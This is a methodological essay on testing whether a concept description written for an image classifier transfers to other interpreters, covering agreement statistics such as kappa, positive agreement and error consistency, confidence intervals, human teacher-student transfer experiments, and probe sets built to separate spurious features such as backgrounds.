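Two interpreters will agree on some images even if neither has understood anything. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure from the social sciences, subtracts this chance agreement. If the classifier says "yes" to a share $a$ of the images and the target to a share $b$, independent answers would match with probability

$$p_e=ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

and kappa rescales the observed agreement $p_o$ so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

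$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose a target reproduces 150 of 200 labels, in this invented pattern:

| | Target says yes | Target says no |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier says yes | 75 | 25 |
| Classifier says no | 25 | 75 |

Fidelity is 75%. Both sides say "yes" half the time, so $p_e=0.5$ and $\kappa=(0.75-0.5)/0.5=0.5$.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if a target copies the classifier's answers on some of the images and guesses at random on the rest, saying "yes" as often as the classifier does, kappa equals the share of copied answers. In the example, the target behaves as if it had copied 100 labels and guessed the other 100, getting half of those guesses right. The result also holds for a target that guesses "yes" more or less often than the classifier, as long as the classifier says "yes" to exactly half of the probe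 set, which is a good reason to choose a balanced set.

Raw fidelity is most misleading when the concept is rare. Suppose the classifier labels 20 of 200 images "yes" and the target labels all 200 "no". Fidelity is 90%, but $p_e$ is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. The target has gained nothing from the description except perhaps a tendency to answer "no".

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes a pair of measures that make this kind of failure visible. If both sides say "yes" to $A$ images, both say "no" to $N$, and they disagree on $D$, then

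$$\text{positive agreement}=\frac{2A}{2A+D}\qquad \text{negative agreement}=\frac{2N}{2N+D}$$

The target that always answers "no" gets 0% positive agreement and 95% negative agreement. Positive agreement is the same as the F1 score, which machine-learning papers use when they treat one set of labels as the truth.

Balanced accuracy, computed with the classifier's labels in place of the true ones, also exposes a target that always says "no", which scores 50%. It is much worse at detecting a target that reads the description too broadly. If the classifier accepts 10 of 1,000 images and the target accepts those 10 plus another 10, the target accepts twice as many images as the classifier. Balanced accuracy is still 99.5%, because the extra 10 are only 1% of the 990 images the classifier rejects. Positive agreement is 67% and kappa is 0.66.

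Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for this weakness. They took descriptions that matched a unit well, randomly marked extra images as fitting until the number of fitting images had doubled, and checked whether the score fell. Balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54% of the units, while F1 did so for almost all of them. Recall, which here means the share of the unit's strongest images that fit the description, never fell. Many studies show people the top-ranked images and ask whether the text fits, which measures only recall. The human check of LaBo's phrases worked this way, so a phrase as broad as "an object" would have received a perfect score.

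A balanced probe set makes kappa easy to interpret, but it can hide an overly broad reading if its negatives are a random sample. With 100 positives and 100 random negatives, the target in the last example would make about one mistake and reach a fidelity of 99.5%. The negatives therefore have to include images that a broader reading would wrongly count as positives.

### Do they make the same mistakes?

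When true labels exist, researchers can ask whether two interpreters go wrong on the same images. Geirhos and colleagues call their measure of this *error consistency*. It uses the formula for kappa, but replaces each answer with a note of whether it was right or wrong. The observed overlap $c_{obs}$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be

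$$c_{exp}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. Error consistency is then

$$\kappa_{err}=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Two interpreters that are each 80% accurate, with independent errors, are both right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Their error consistency is 0 because they share no more mistakes than chance would produce. On a yes-or-no task with balanced classes and errors spread evenly across them, kappa for the same answers is $(0.68-0.5)/0.5=0.36$. It is positive because both interpreters usually give the correct answer.

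This difference is useful when a description correctly reports a mistaken rule, such as "an animal on grass" when the true concept is "striped". A target that interprets the words as the classifier does will repeat the classifier's mistakes. These repeated mistakes are good evidence of transfer, since a target that only guessed the intended concept wouldn't make them.

Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to compare people with image classifiers. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, error consistency averaged 0.33 between pairs of people and only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. It reached 0.71 between ResNet-50 and another network, CORnet-S. The networks date from 2020 or earlier, and newer models may come closer to people. Still, using only models as targets is risky because two models can share mistakes that no person would make.

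The measure has some limits that matter for the test:

- It stops working near perfect accuracy. Klein and colleagues point out that it is undefined if both interpreters make no errors, and always 0 if exactly one of them makes none. In the example with 100 photographs, the person made no errors, so error consistency would be 0 whatever the classifier did.
- It can't be high when the accuracies differ a lot. If one interpreter is 95% accurate and the other 75%, the maximum is 0.27, even if the better one makes no mistake that the other doesn't also make.
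- With more than two classes, it counts two different wrong answers as agreement, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, object. If two interpreters mislabel the same 50 of 200 images but always choose different wrong classes, their error consistency is a perfect 1, although they gave the same label to only 150.

Goel and colleagues propose a replacement, CAPA, which compares the answers themselves and can also use the probability each model assigns to every answer. If two models give "yes" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, comparing their labels shows complete disagreement, while CAPA shows that their probabilities are nearly identical. For plain yes-or-no labels, CAPA reduces to error consistency. Fidelity and kappa compare labels directly, so they don't have the problem with different wrong answers.

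### Choosing a cut-off for similarity scores

If a model like CLIP labels images by applying a cut-off to the cosine, the source interpreter's cut-off usually won't suit another model. In a made-up example, the source gives matching images a cosine of about 0.28 and other images about 0.22, with a cut-off at 0.25. The target gives the same two groups 0.12 and 0.05. The target's cosines separate the groups perfectly, but all of them fall below the source's cut-off, so every image is labeled "no" and fidelity on a balanced set is 50%.

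Setting the target's cut-off on the probe set to maximise agreement with the classifier would make the opposite mistake, because the target would then use information from the classifier's labels that wasn't in the description. A better method is to set the cut-off on other concepts, using human-written descriptions, and then keep it fixed. Another is to have the target accept the highest-scoring half of a balanced probe set. This gives the target the number of images the classifier accepted, though not which ones, and the report should mention it.

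Researchers can also avoid absolute cut-offs by comparing scores. When Ogata and colleagues tested image encoders, they labelled a new image positive if it was more similar to the positive example than to the negative examples on average. They compared images with images, but a version for text could compare the description with a fixed set of rival descriptions, which the target would also receive.

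A ranking measure needs no cut-off. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the target gives a higher score to a random image the classifier accepted than to a random image it rejected. In the invented case above, AUC is 1, which shows that the low fidelity came from the cut-off. For rare concepts, AUC has the same weakness as balanced accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the area under the precision-recall curve does better. This measure falls when wrong images appear among the top-scoring ones.

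### When an interpreter changes its answers

Many chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model says "yes" to an image 90% of the time, two runs agree with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. Source fidelity is therefore 100% by construction only for the run that produced the recorded labels. If every image in the probe set were like this one, a fresh run of the source interpreter would have a fidelity of 82%, and a target with 80% fidelity would match the labels about as well as the source itself does. When the source's answers vary like this, the transfer gap should be measured from the fidelity of a fresh run rather than from 100%.

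Taking a majority vote over several runs removes much of this noise. In the example, two majority labels agree 98% of the time when each is based on five runs. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) collected ten responses for each image and type of question when testing whether a model could recognise the images. Repeated runs make each image's label more stable, but 200 images with ten runs each are still a sample of 200 images.

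### How many images and how many concepts

A fidelity of 75% on 200 images is an estimate. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion $\hat p$ is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

which gives 75% plus or minus 6 points. Kappa is twice as uncertain in this balanced example, at 0.5 plus or minus 0.12, because it stretches the range from 50% to 100% over the range from 0 to 1.

The formula fails for high scores on small sets. A target that matches 20 labels out of 20 gets an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies there is no uncertainty. In Anglin's simulations with fewer than 50 cases and high true scores, the 95% intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. Anglin prefers the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures before applying the same formula. For 20 out of 20,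 this interval runs from 81% to 100%.

Anglin also calculates how many cases a study needs for an Agresti-Coull interval of a given width:

| True score | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

Only images that enter into the measure count toward the sample size in the table. If the measure is the share of the classifier's positives that the target also accepts, and a quarter of the probe set is positive, the set has to be four times as large as the table indicates. Error consistency needs even more images. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 per interpreter, with accuracies near 75% and no higher than 90%. When they recalculated a well-known comparison of 52 models with people, every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the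 ranking.

All of these numbers assume that the images are independent. That is reasonable for one description and a random set of images, but a claim about a classifier that writes descriptions has to rest on many concepts. If a target misunderstands one description, it will probably get many of that concept's images wrong together. Anglin treats the same problem for texts by the same person. With $B$ images for each concept and a correlation $\rho$ between results within a concept, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

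$$\text{design effect}=1+\rho(B-1)$$

An invented study has 600 labels in total, a fidelity of 75% and a correlation of 0.1. The interval depends heavily on how the study divides its labels:

| Design | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 independent labels | 1 | 600 | ±3.5 points |
| 60 concepts, 10 images each | 1.9 | 316 | ±4.8 points |
| 20 concepts, 30 images each | 3.9 | 154 | ±6.8 points |

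Adding concepts is therefore better than adding images per concept. The correlation could easily be higher than 0.1, since a description may transfer almost completely or hardly at all. At a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the design with 20 concepts would be about 14 points either way.

A *hierarchical bootstrap* handles this without a formula. The computer draws concepts at random from the study, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the study had. It then draws images the same way within each chosen concept, calculates the fidelity, and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, intervals from a version of this method with a few imaginary cases added contained the true value 94.7% of the time. Intervals from a similar version that redrew only the people contained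 it 91.7% of the time.

Each bootstrap draw for the transfer gap should keep the source's and the target's answers to the same image together. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap with 10,000 draws to compare model performance on two related tasks. Pairing usually narrows the interval, because an image that is hard for both interpreters barely affects the difference. Suppose a description written afterwards has a source fidelity of 85% and a target fidelity of 80% on 200 images. Only the source matches the classifier on 20 of those images, and only the target matches it on 10. The gap is then 5 points, plus or minus 5.3. Ignoring the pairing would widen that margin to 7.4 points.

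### Fixing the pass mark beforehand

Researchers have to choose a question, a cut-off, a measure and a set of targets. If they pick the best combination after seeing the results, they favour lucky results, just as a large search over descriptions does. If the pass mark is 80% on 200 images, a target with a true fidelity of 75% passes by luck about 6% of the time. If the researchers try eight wordings of the question and report the best result, that chance rises to 39%, assuming the results are independent. Answers to different wordings are usually related, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 6%.

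The pass mark should apply to the upper end of the interval, not only to the estimate. Otherwise a small study has an advantage, since with few images almost any gap is "not significantly different from zero". In the paired example, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 10.3 points, so the data are compatible with no gap but also with a gap of 10 points. If the whole interval must lie below 10, the description narrowly fails. The rule should also set a minimum for positive agreement, so that a target can't pass by answering "no" to nearly everything.

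No formula sets the pass mark, but the rate at which two people who share a language label images alike is a more realistic standard than 100%. Even they disagree on some images, so requiring 100% would fail descriptions that people understand perfectly well.

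## What score to expect: how well people pass concepts to one another

Even two people who share a language lose something when one explains a concept to the other. *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet* (Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, 2019) measured this loss in an experiment much like the test for classifiers. One person learned a concept from labelled pictures and explained it in words, and then both people labelled the same new pictures. The first person corresponds to the classifier, the explanation to the description, and the second person to the target interpreter.

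### Teachers and students label the same creatures

Chopra and colleagues recruited 224 people online and paired each "teacher" with a "student". The pictures were computer drawings of flowers, bugs, birds, fish and trees, with five to seven yes-or-no features for each kind. Fifty invented species followed rules that used either one feature, such as bugs without wings, or several, such as flowers with purple petals or thorns.

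For each species, the teacher clicked through 50 creatures to find out which ones belonged to it, while the student waited. The two then talked freely in a chatroom. Only the student could end the conversation, so the teacher couldn't rush it. Afterwards, both separately picked out the members of the species from 50 new creatures, without access to the chat. Each person's bonus depended on both scores, so the teacher had a reason to explain well.

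Students were 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers (95% interval 2.7 to 8.2 points). On average, a student and teacher gave different answers on 11.1 of the 50 creatures, so the test's fidelity score was about 78%. This 22% disagreement was about four times the accuracy gap because each person also made mistakes that the other didn't.

Language probably doesn't explain all of it. People misclick, and these participants had to remember the rule because they couldn't reread the chat. For three of the species, a few teachers explained the concept properly but labelled the new creatures badly. The teachers didn't label the same creatures twice, so we don't know how often they would have contradicted themselves.

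### The student learns the teacher's version of the concept

A fidelity of 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a student would agree with someone else's teacher. Chopra and colleagues found out by reshuffling the pairs on paper and counting the differences again:

| Student compared with | Differences out of 50 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Their own teacher | 11.1 | 78% |
| A random teacher of the same concept | 13.5 | 73% |
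| A random teacher from the whole study | 19.9 | 60% |

The fully random pairs had mostly learned different concepts, so their 60% is roughly what chance produces when people accept some creatures and reject others. Students achieved 44% of the possible improvement over that level, since $(19.9-11.1)/19.9$ is about 0.44. Kappa corrects for chance in the same way.

The comparison within a concept is more demanding. Another teacher of "bugs without wings" has seen the same evidence and probably learned much the same rule, so a student should agree with that teacher fairly often. Students still agreed more with their own teachers, though only by 2.4 creatures out of 50. This difference is unlikely to be luck, because 95% of the reshuffles within concepts gave an average between 13.2 and 13.9.

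The extra agreement suggests that students picked up their own teacher's version of the concept, including the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher wrongly concluded that the species needs both purple petals and thorns, a student who understood the explanation would reject the same flowers as the teacher. Pairs might also have agreed more because both members met each concept at the same point in their game and had equal practice, but this effect seems too weak to explain much.

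Agreement was also higher for concepts that teachers had learned well. Across the 50 concepts, the teachers' average accuracy had a correlation of −0.75 with the number of differences. Chopra and colleagues take accuracy as a sign of confidence and suggest that language works better when the teacher is sure of the rule. That may be true, but part of the correlation is inevitable, because two people who both make few mistakes will rarely give different answers.

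### Unusual words and the chance to ask

Some concepts lost much more than others between teacher and student. Chopra and colleagues looked at these concepts and found that a few teachers had used odd words. One described the bugs without wings as "like a worm". Another, whose flowers had purple petals or thorns, wrote about "sharp edge branches and some tails". Most other teachers used the words "wings" and "thorns". The odd wording may have come from confused teachers, features that are hard to name, or both.

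A description that a classifier has found by search could easily resemble these messages, because an interpreter can give "like a worm" a high score on wingless bugs. The students could at least ask what the teacher meant. Of the 2,763 messages about the concepts, 1,751 (63%) were part of the follow-up conversation, and the rest were statements that teachers made without prompting. Many follow-ups may have been just "yes" or "okay", and the experiment had no version without follow-ups, so it can't show how much the conversation helped. A reader can't question a fixed description, so 78% may be too much to expect from one. But a reader who can see the description while labelling doesn't have to remember it.

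*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing a fixed text. In its game, a teacher sent written messages about which coloured shapes were worth points, and the learner couldn't reply. After ten rounds, learners had to say which of eight kinds of object were valuable. They got fewer right when the rule was more complex, although complexity mattered less with language than with demonstrations. The teachers watched the learner play between messages, so they could still correct a misunderstanding.

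A second experiment hid the shapes and colours from some of the teachers, who could see only where the valuable objects were. They had to write about positions on the screen, and their learners did badly on all but the simplest rules. So a description needs features that both the writer and the reader can identify. If a vision model relies on a feature that English has no word for, readers may have the same trouble with its description.

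### Written instructions for grid puzzles

The best evidence on fixed texts comes from LARC, a collection of instructions that people wrote for other people. *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) built it from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver must work out the rule and draw the output for a new input.

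In LARC, a "describer" saw the examples and wrote instructions in three parts: what the input looks like, how large the output should be, and how to make it. The describer then had to solve the puzzle, and the researchers discarded the instructions of anyone who failed. A "builder" received only the text and a new input grid. The final data came from 323 people, who earned a bonus for every successful communication.

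Builders solved 354 of the 400 puzzles, or 88%, but a puzzle counted as solved if at least one builder got it right from one description. Describers passed their own check about 75% of the time. Builders got the right output in about 50% of their attempts, even though the check had already removed the worst descriptions. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts per puzzle would be enough to solve 87.5% of the puzzles at least once.

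The way Acquaviva and colleagues collected the texts also made success more likely. An algorithm decided whether the next participant should try an existing description or write a new one, and new describers could read earlier ones that had passed the check. This is a sensible and efficient way to collect good reference descriptions, but it amounts to searching many texts for one that works, so the 88% greatly overstates how well a first attempt would transfer.

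The builders' 50% isn't directly comparable with the students' 78% either, because a student can often guess a yes-or-no label correctly, while a builder has to get every cell of the grid right. A builder with an independent 99% chance of getting each cell right would complete a 100-cell grid without a mistake only 37% of the time.

Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases from successful instructions. Direct commands were about as common as phrases that pointed out what to look at and phrases that let the builder check the result, such as "You should end up with all blue boxes touching each other". Describers also often restated things in different words. In a fixed text, these checks and restatements may partly replace the questions a builder could ask in a chat. But all the phrases came from descriptions that succeeded, so we can't tell whether failed ones had fewer checks and restatements.

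This matters for classifiers because many of them produce a single short phrase. A person explaining "a striped animal" to a stranger might add that the background doesn't matter. But if a search scores descriptions only on a support set where the striped animals are always on grass, adding this doesn't improve the score.

### Machines reading the same instructions

Acquaviva and colleagues also gave the texts to program-synthesis systems, which translate instructions into a small computer program and run it. The programming language had 103 basic operations, such as "reflect" and "fill with a colour". They tested the systems on 183 puzzles that people had already solved from the text. The best system solved one puzzle from the text alone, 18 from the example grids alone, and 22 when it had both, plus extra training on artificial descriptions.

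People had used the text successfully, so it contained enough information. The systems failed because their programming language couldn't express every rule and because they treated each phrase as a command, even those that only gave context or a way to check the result. They did better with examples mainly because they could run a candidate program on them and discard it if the output was wrong. A target interpreter in a fidelity test can't check its work this way.

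CLIP did little better on an easier task, in which it had to choose which of two descriptions belonged to an input grid. The wrong description came from a random other puzzle. CLIP chose correctly 64% of the time, but only 56% after the researchers replaced every colour word with the word "COLOR", so most of its small advantage over guessing came from matching colours. Length may be another problem. Ye, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning*, point out that CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, while the original LARC texts average 154. About half the texts would lose their endings. They had a language model shorten the texts to 42 tokens on average. This solves the length problem, but in a transfer test the shortened text would be a new description, so the source interpreter would have to read it too.

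Language models improved on these results. Acquaviva and colleagues later gave GPT-4 the 354 puzzles that had successful instructions, with the grids written out as text. GPT-4 was given the instructions, the examples or both, and it solved 109 puzzles under at least one of these three conditions, so its score from instructions alone was at most 31%. In one failure, the instruction to drill a hole was too ambiguous without the examples.

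In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 turn LARC's human-written descriptions into Python programs. It solved 45 of 100 randomly chosen puzzles when it could test the programs on the examples and revise them up to three times, and 38 without revisions. When GPT-4 had to apply the descriptions without writing a program, it solved 19, the same number as with descriptions it had written itself. The human-written descriptions made a difference only when GPT-4 could carry them out precisely, as programs.

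Wang and colleagues also had a person pick out a correct description for each puzzle from those GPT-4 had written, if there was one. The person found one for 49 puzzles, and GPT-4 wrote a working program for 33 of these. For the other 16, GPT-4 failed even though it had written the description itself and had the examples to check against. A person's judgment that a description is correct is therefore poor evidence that a given model can use it.

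By 2025, a system could solve most of the original puzzles with plain English instructions. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes how the language model Grok-4 writes up to 40 sets of instructions for a puzzle and other copies of Grok-4 try them on the examples. The system keeps and revises the best ones. It scored 79.6% on the first version of ARC and 29.4% on the harder second version. As with L3, the same model that selected the instructions also carried them out, so these scores don't show whether another model or a person could follow them.

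Current models could probably follow most of LARC's instructions, but apparently no one has published results for them with the text alone. A new study would need new puzzles, because LARC's puzzles and instructions have been online for years and may be in the models' training data.

### What a test between models should borrow

For simple yes-or-no concepts, 78% is a useful first reference point, but it shouldn't become a universal pass mark, because it averages over easy and hard concepts and depends on chance agreement. On a balanced probe set, where chance is 50%, a fidelity of 78% gives a kappa of 0.56, which is higher than the students' 0.44.

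Measuring the human level on the same images would be better. Some people would learn the concept from the support set, write a description and label the probe set. Others would label the probe set from the description alone. If these readers match the writers on 85% of the images, a target model that matches the classifier on 84% has done about as well as a person would. If the target matches on only 70%, some information that people can pass on has been lost.

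The reshuffling is just as useful, and it costs very little. Researchers can train the classifier several times on different support sets for the same concept, which gives them $m$ descriptions. The source and the target each label the same probe images from every description. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of images on which the source's labels from description $i$ match the target's labels from description $j$. Then

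$$\text{own}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i A_{ii}\qquad\text{swapped}=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}A_{ij}$$

The first number is the ordinary fidelity, averaged over descriptions. The second is like comparing students with other teachers of the same concept. Five descriptions give 20 swapped pairs. Swapping descriptions between different concepts gives the lower baseline, which measures how much agreement comes from chance.

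Suppose the true concept is "striped", and two training runs produce the descriptions "a striped animal" and "an animal on grass". The source reads both as an English speaker would. The probe set has 25 photographs of each combination of striped or plain animal and grass or sand. One target reads the descriptions properly. Another ignores them and always looks for stripes, perhaps because someone left the class name in its prompt:

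| Target | Own description | Swapped description |
|---|---|---|
| Reads both descriptions as the source does | 100% | 50% |
| Always looks for stripes | 75% | 75% |

The second target has learned nothing from the wording of the descriptions, because it agrees with the source just as often when they are swapped. Its fidelity of 75% is still close to what the students achieved and well above the 50% that random guessing would give.

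The method works only if the descriptions differ. If every training run produces "a striped animal" and both interpreters read it correctly, the own and swapped scores will both be 100%, and the lack of a difference isn't a failure. Training runs are more likely to produce different rules when the support sets are small and several features coincide in them. The probe images must then include images that those rules classify differently.

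## Choosing images on which the readings can come apart

A probe set can reveal a difference between two readings only if it contains images that get different labels under the two readings. Photographs similar to those in the support set include few such images. Suppose the source interpreter reads "a striped animal" as "on grass", and 95% of the new photographs repeat the support set's pairing of stripes with grass. A target interpreter that reads the words normally will agree with the source on those 95%, so only about ten photographs in a set of 200 could expose the difference.

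*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by the type of camera used, because owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. A few phone pictures of foxes might show that the network is relying on the camera.

Researchers can look for more revealing images by separating features that usually occur together, changing the style or origin of the images, or searching for images on which two interpreters disagree.

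### Separating a feature from its companions

If stripes usually come with grass, the probe set should contain every combination of the two. In an invented example, it has 50 photographs of each combination, and a target reading "a striped animal" gives the classifier's label this often:

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Striped animal | 48 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Plain animal | 20 of 50 | 48 of 50 |

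The target agrees with the classifier on 96 of the 100 images where stripes and grass are both present or both absent, but on only 40 of the 100 where just one is present. Fidelity over the whole set is 136 out of 200, or 68%. A target that agreed on 68 of 100 images in each group would get the same score, but its disagreements would be unrelated to grass. Here the groups differ by 56 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10.

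The overall score also depends on how many images of each kind the researchers include. If a share $q$ of the probe set separates stripes from grass, fidelity is

$$\mathrm{Fid}=(1-q)\times 0.96+q\times 0.40$$

This gives 93% for $q=0.05$, which is roughly what a random sample of familiar photographs would contain, and 68% for $q=0.5$, even though the interpreters are the same. A report should therefore give the agreement in each cell as well as the total.

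Researchers can find likely companions by listing whatever else the positive support images have in common, such as the background, the lighting or the distance from the camera. They should also consider how an interpreter could misread the words. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 failures in CLIP models, which fell into four groups: words with two senses ("crane"), compound names ("Egyptian cat"), writing inside the image, and misleading visual cues. A probe set for "a striped animal" might therefore include a plain animal next to a sign with the word "striped". It could also include grass without any animal, since models may rely on the background even when the object is missing (*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

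Every extra yes-or-no companion doubles the number of combinations. Three companions and the described feature make 16 combinations, or 800 images at 50 per combination. Changing one companion at a time needs only eight combinations, but it misses errors that an interpreter makes only when two companions change together.

Existing photographs can supply some of these sets. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses pairs of similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie-chicken. It trains a classifier on photographs in which each species has its own background, then tests it on some photographs with the same backgrounds and some with the backgrounds swapped. Researchers could choose the support set and probe set for a language-bottleneck classifier in the same way.

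An image generator can help with rare combinations. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) has a language model write captions for unlikely scenes, such as a small wooden boat in a modern bathroom, and turns them into pictures. When the language model chose random categories itself, it kept repeating the same ones, so it's better to draw the combinations from a prepared list.

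### Misleading backgrounds in practice

CLIP's results on Waterbirds, a dataset that shows birds against matching and mismatched backgrounds, are a real counterpart to the invented table. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports these accuracies:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP's average accuracy is 93.7% for birds in their usual surroundings and 80.3% for birds in other surroundings. A reader who made no mistakes would agree with CLIP at these rates. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs and recognised only about 42% of the spiders on beaches, which is worse than guessing.

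Waterbirds covers a single pair of categories. Wang, Lin and colleagues built a larger collection, CounterAnimal, from photographs on the nature website iNaturalist (*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, 2024). They labelled the backgrounds by hand and kept 45 kinds of animal for which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. They put photographs with each animal's best background for the model in an easy group and those with its worst in a hard group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

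Averaged over the collection, the accuracy of the CLIP model used to choose the backgrounds fell by 30.2 points from the easy group to the hard one. The 20 other CLIP models in the comparison fell by between 9.4 and 24.2 points. The hard backgrounds therefore lowered accuracy for all the models, but most for the one used to choose them. If researchers pick hard images for a probe set based on the source interpreter's mistakes, the source's results on those images will likewise look worse than they should.

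Later work suggests that the background explains only part of these drops. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut the animals out and placed them on plain grey. If the backgrounds had caused the whole drop, it should have disappeared, but for one CLIP model it shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. With AlphaCLIP, a version that takes a mask marking the animal but still receives the background, the drop only shrank from 17.0 to 15.2. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may be harder by about 8 to 10 points whatever the background. The grey versions were also cropped to the animal, so part of the improvement could come from making small animals larger.

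To study individual mistakes, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, hid one region of an image at a time, measured how much CLIP's score fell, and checked whether the regions that mattered most belonged to the animal or the background. By this measure, the background was responsible for 6.2% of mistakes in CounterAnimal's easy group and 7.3% in its hard group. Most mistakes were between similar species, such as calling a jaguar a cheetah. The measure probably understates the influence of backgrounds, since a little grass could change a close decision between two cats even if the cat's own features matter more.

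Agarwal and colleagues then made their own test, COVAR, by having an image editor put objects from 33 categories into 20 different settings. One CLIP model lost 24 points of accuracy on average. Its accuracy hardly fell for some categories but fell by more than 50 points for others, so a result for one concept is a poor guide to the result for another. A larger CLIP model's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 32.6% when they changed the object's size and to 30.3% when they changed the viewpoint. Changing the size nearly doubled the share of mistakes caused by the background, from 15.7% to 30.2%, but changing the viewpoint hardly raised it.

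In the table of stripes and grass, if the striped animals on sand happen to be further away than those on grass, low agreement might come from their smaller size in the image. Researchers should match the cells for size, viewpoint and sharpness, or at least check whether they differ.

Chat models have related weaknesses. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly because of a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. For each question, they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same right answer. They kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. On the pictures with the cue, 15 models scored between 23% and 51%, where guessing would give 41%, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The way the cues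 were selected explains part of this gap, and newer models may do better. A prompt that warned about misleading features raised GPT-4o's score from 42.9% to 58.1%, which is another reason to keep the question fixed.

Crossing can miss a misreading when both interpreters rely on the same companion. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 image models and measured how much accuracy each lost on each class when the usual cues were absent. The average correlation between two models' losses was 0.69, so different models tend to lose accuracy on the same classes. If the source and the target both read "striped" as "on grass", they will agree in all four cells. But researchers who choose an image of a striped animal on sand know its true label, so they would see that both interpreters get it wrong.

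### Changing the style or origin of the images

Crossing only works for companions that someone has thought of. A change of style can expose others. Sketches remove the usual backgrounds and textures, and photographs from another country or camera may break coincidences that nobody noticed. But many things change at once, so a fall in agreement doesn't identify the feature behind it. The fall may simply mean that the target can't recognise sketches, which needs a separate control.

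Even a modest change of photograph can make a description much less useful. In *AcrossPlace*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model caption street photographs. SigLIP2, which works much like CLIP, then used each caption to find the right place among 1,349. In one condition, the gallery contained the captioned photographs. In the other, it contained a different photograph of each place, typically taken years earlier or later from a similar angle. The captions and the number of candidates stayed the same.

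A version of SigLIP2 with extra training on places ranked the right photograph first for 19.69% of captions with the original photographs and for 12.31% with the new ones. The 95% interval for the drop is 5.5 to 9.2 points. Without the extra training, SigLIP2 went from 5.71% to 4.89%, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of 2.2 points to a rise of 0.5, so its accuracy may not have changed. In a larger test on other cities, its accuracy clearly dropped, from 2.99% to 1.27%.

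The experiment shows that a caption's fit with its own photograph can overstate how well it works on others. It doesn't measure agreement between readers, because it used one interpreter at a time. Some of the drop on new photographs may have nothing to do with how SigLIP2 interprets captions, because a caption that mentions a red car is false of a photograph without one. A reviewer checked 240 captions and found that the new photograph clearly showed enough of the described evidence in only 148 cases.

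Probe images need a similar check, because an image can't test how an interpreter reads a description if the change of style has removed the described feature. In a pencil sketch, for example, an interpreter can still judge whether an animal is striped but not whether it is brown.

### Searching for disagreements

A more direct method is to look for the images on which two interpreters disagree most, which Golan and colleagues call *controversial stimuli*. At least one interpreter must be wrong about each of these images, and people can then judge which one is closer to ordinary usage.

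Golan and colleagues worked with networks that recognise handwritten digits. Their score for an image is high only if one network sees, say, a 7 and no 3, while the other sees a 3 and no 7. For a yes-or-no description $w$, the same idea gives

$$c(x)=\min\{f(x;w),\;1-g(x;w)\}$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the probabilities that the source and the target assign to "yes". If the source gives an image 0.9 and the target gives it 0.2, the score is 0.8. If the target gives it 0.6, the score is only 0.4. Swapping $f$ and $g$ finds images that the target accepts and the source rejects. The probabilities have to be comparable, or a generally cautious target will seem to disagree about everything. Golan and colleagues adjusted each network's confidence beforehand for a similar reason.

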